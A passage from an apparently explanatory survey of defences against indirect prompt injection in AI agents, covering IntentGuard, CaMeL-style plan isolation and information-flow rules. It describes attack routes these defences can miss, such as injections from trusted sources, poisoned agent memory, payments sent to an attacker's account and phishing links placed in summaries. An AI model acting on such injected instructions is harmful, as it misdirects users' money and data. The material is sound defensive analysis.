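Several defences try to make the model itself treat outside text only as data. A developer can train it to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for such text. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, object that this training is costly and that why it works is hard to tell.

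IntentGuard makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers. A program then looks for each instruction in the input. If one matches text from an untrusted source, the system either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again. An email can therefore contain instructions without triggering the defence, as long as the model doesn't plan to follow them.

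Kang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write anything in the untrusted text and knows everything about the model and the defence. In one test with a web agent, the defence cut the success rate of attacks optimised with PAIR from 100% to 8.5% for Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% for gpt-oss-20B. The agents completed as much ordinary work with the defence as without it in all but one setting.

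These results are good for a defence that reduces usefulness so little, but they aren't a guarantee. IntentGuard works only if the model reports its intentions accurately, and an attacker will try to make it omit one. The attacks were also automated, and in the contest by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in scenarios where an automated search had failed.

### Restricting what outside text can cause

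A stricter design assumes that the model may believe anything it reads and limits the consequences. In a plan-based defence, the system decides which actions to take from the user's request before any outside text can influence the choice. CaMeL works on this principle. In the notation used earlier, *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the outside data. In a simplified form that is an inference from such designs, the sequence of actions π must satisfy

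$$\pi(s,u,d) = \pi(s,u,d') \quad \text{for all } d \text{ and } d'.$$

This guarantees that no text the attacker writes can add an action to the plan, whether it is a blatant order, a string of gibberish or ten thousand hidden words.

Information-flow designs are more flexible. They track where each piece of data came from and restrict how it can influence sensitive actions. In the GitHub attack, for example, a rule could keep a private project's data out of a public one, however convincing the issue looked. The agent could still read the issue and repair the code.

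The flexibility matters because some users want an agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask the agent to complete all the tasks listed in an email, and a plan made without reading the email can't include them. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the email as trusted, which restores the agent's usefulness but removes the protection for that email. The usefulness lost to the defence therefore depends on how many users want this kind of help, so a loss measured on one benchmark may not predict the loss in another product.

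CaMeL let through only one of the rewritten injections in the small test by Chang and colleagues, who also describe several attacks that restrictions on untrusted sources can miss:

- The injection may come from a source that the system trusts, such as a colleague's email or an installed skill file.
- A rule stored in the agent's memory may return later as trusted guidance, so the system also has to control what the agent stores and how it uses it.
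- The agent may take the expected action with the wrong details. If a system checks only that the user asked for a payment, the money can still go to the attacker's account.
- The harm may be in the answer itself, such as a phishing link in a summary.

Tighter rules, such as requiring the account number to come from the user, can help with the wrong account. The last problem is harder to fix because a summary has to depend on the document. A seller who wants a better recommendation, or a job applicant who wants a higher rank, only has to influence the answer.

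These designs suit defence against unconstrained injectors because their guarantee doesn't depend on any limit on the text. They offer little against a user who asks for harmful text, because the system trusts his message and makes its plan from it, and the harmful result is the answer he requested. A developer can still restrict what the user may cause, for example by preventing a support bot from issuing large refunds. But stopping a harmful explanation requires judging the content, either through the model's own training or with a filter.

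The table compares how these defences, and giving the model only the displayed text, would work against the attackers discussed earlier. Its entries are inferred from each attacker's limits, and no study has tested all the combinations.

| Attacker and class | Adversarial training | Certificates | Restricting what outside text can cause | Giving the model only displayed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
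| User jailbreaking a chatbot: unconstrained | Helps most against attacks like those in training | Cover short additions to a recognised request, which he can avoid | Little help, because the request is his own | No help |
| Injector on a page nobody reads: unconstrained | Helps if training included planted instructions | No help, because he can write too much | Strong for actions, weak for the content of answers | No help, because he can write in plain view |
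| Seller steering a shopping assistant: content-constrained | The same | Little help, because he can reword the listing | Can stop unwanted purchases, but not a biased recommendation | Little help unless somebody checks the listing |
| Job applicant: non-suspicious | The same, but hidden lists of skills contain no instruction | No help, because he can rewrite the page | Little help, because the ranking has to depend on the résumé | Strong, because the recruiter can see what the model reads |
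| Someone tampering with a code package: content-preserving | Helps if training included planted instructions | Little help, because the package has room for long comments | Strong for actions if the system treats the package as untrusted | Removes hidden characters but leaves visible comments |
| Company altering an agreed contract: indistinguishable | Fits small pixel changes if the model reads images | Fit small pixel changes, within a small distance | Strong for actions, weak for a false summary | Leaves no usable change if the model reads text |
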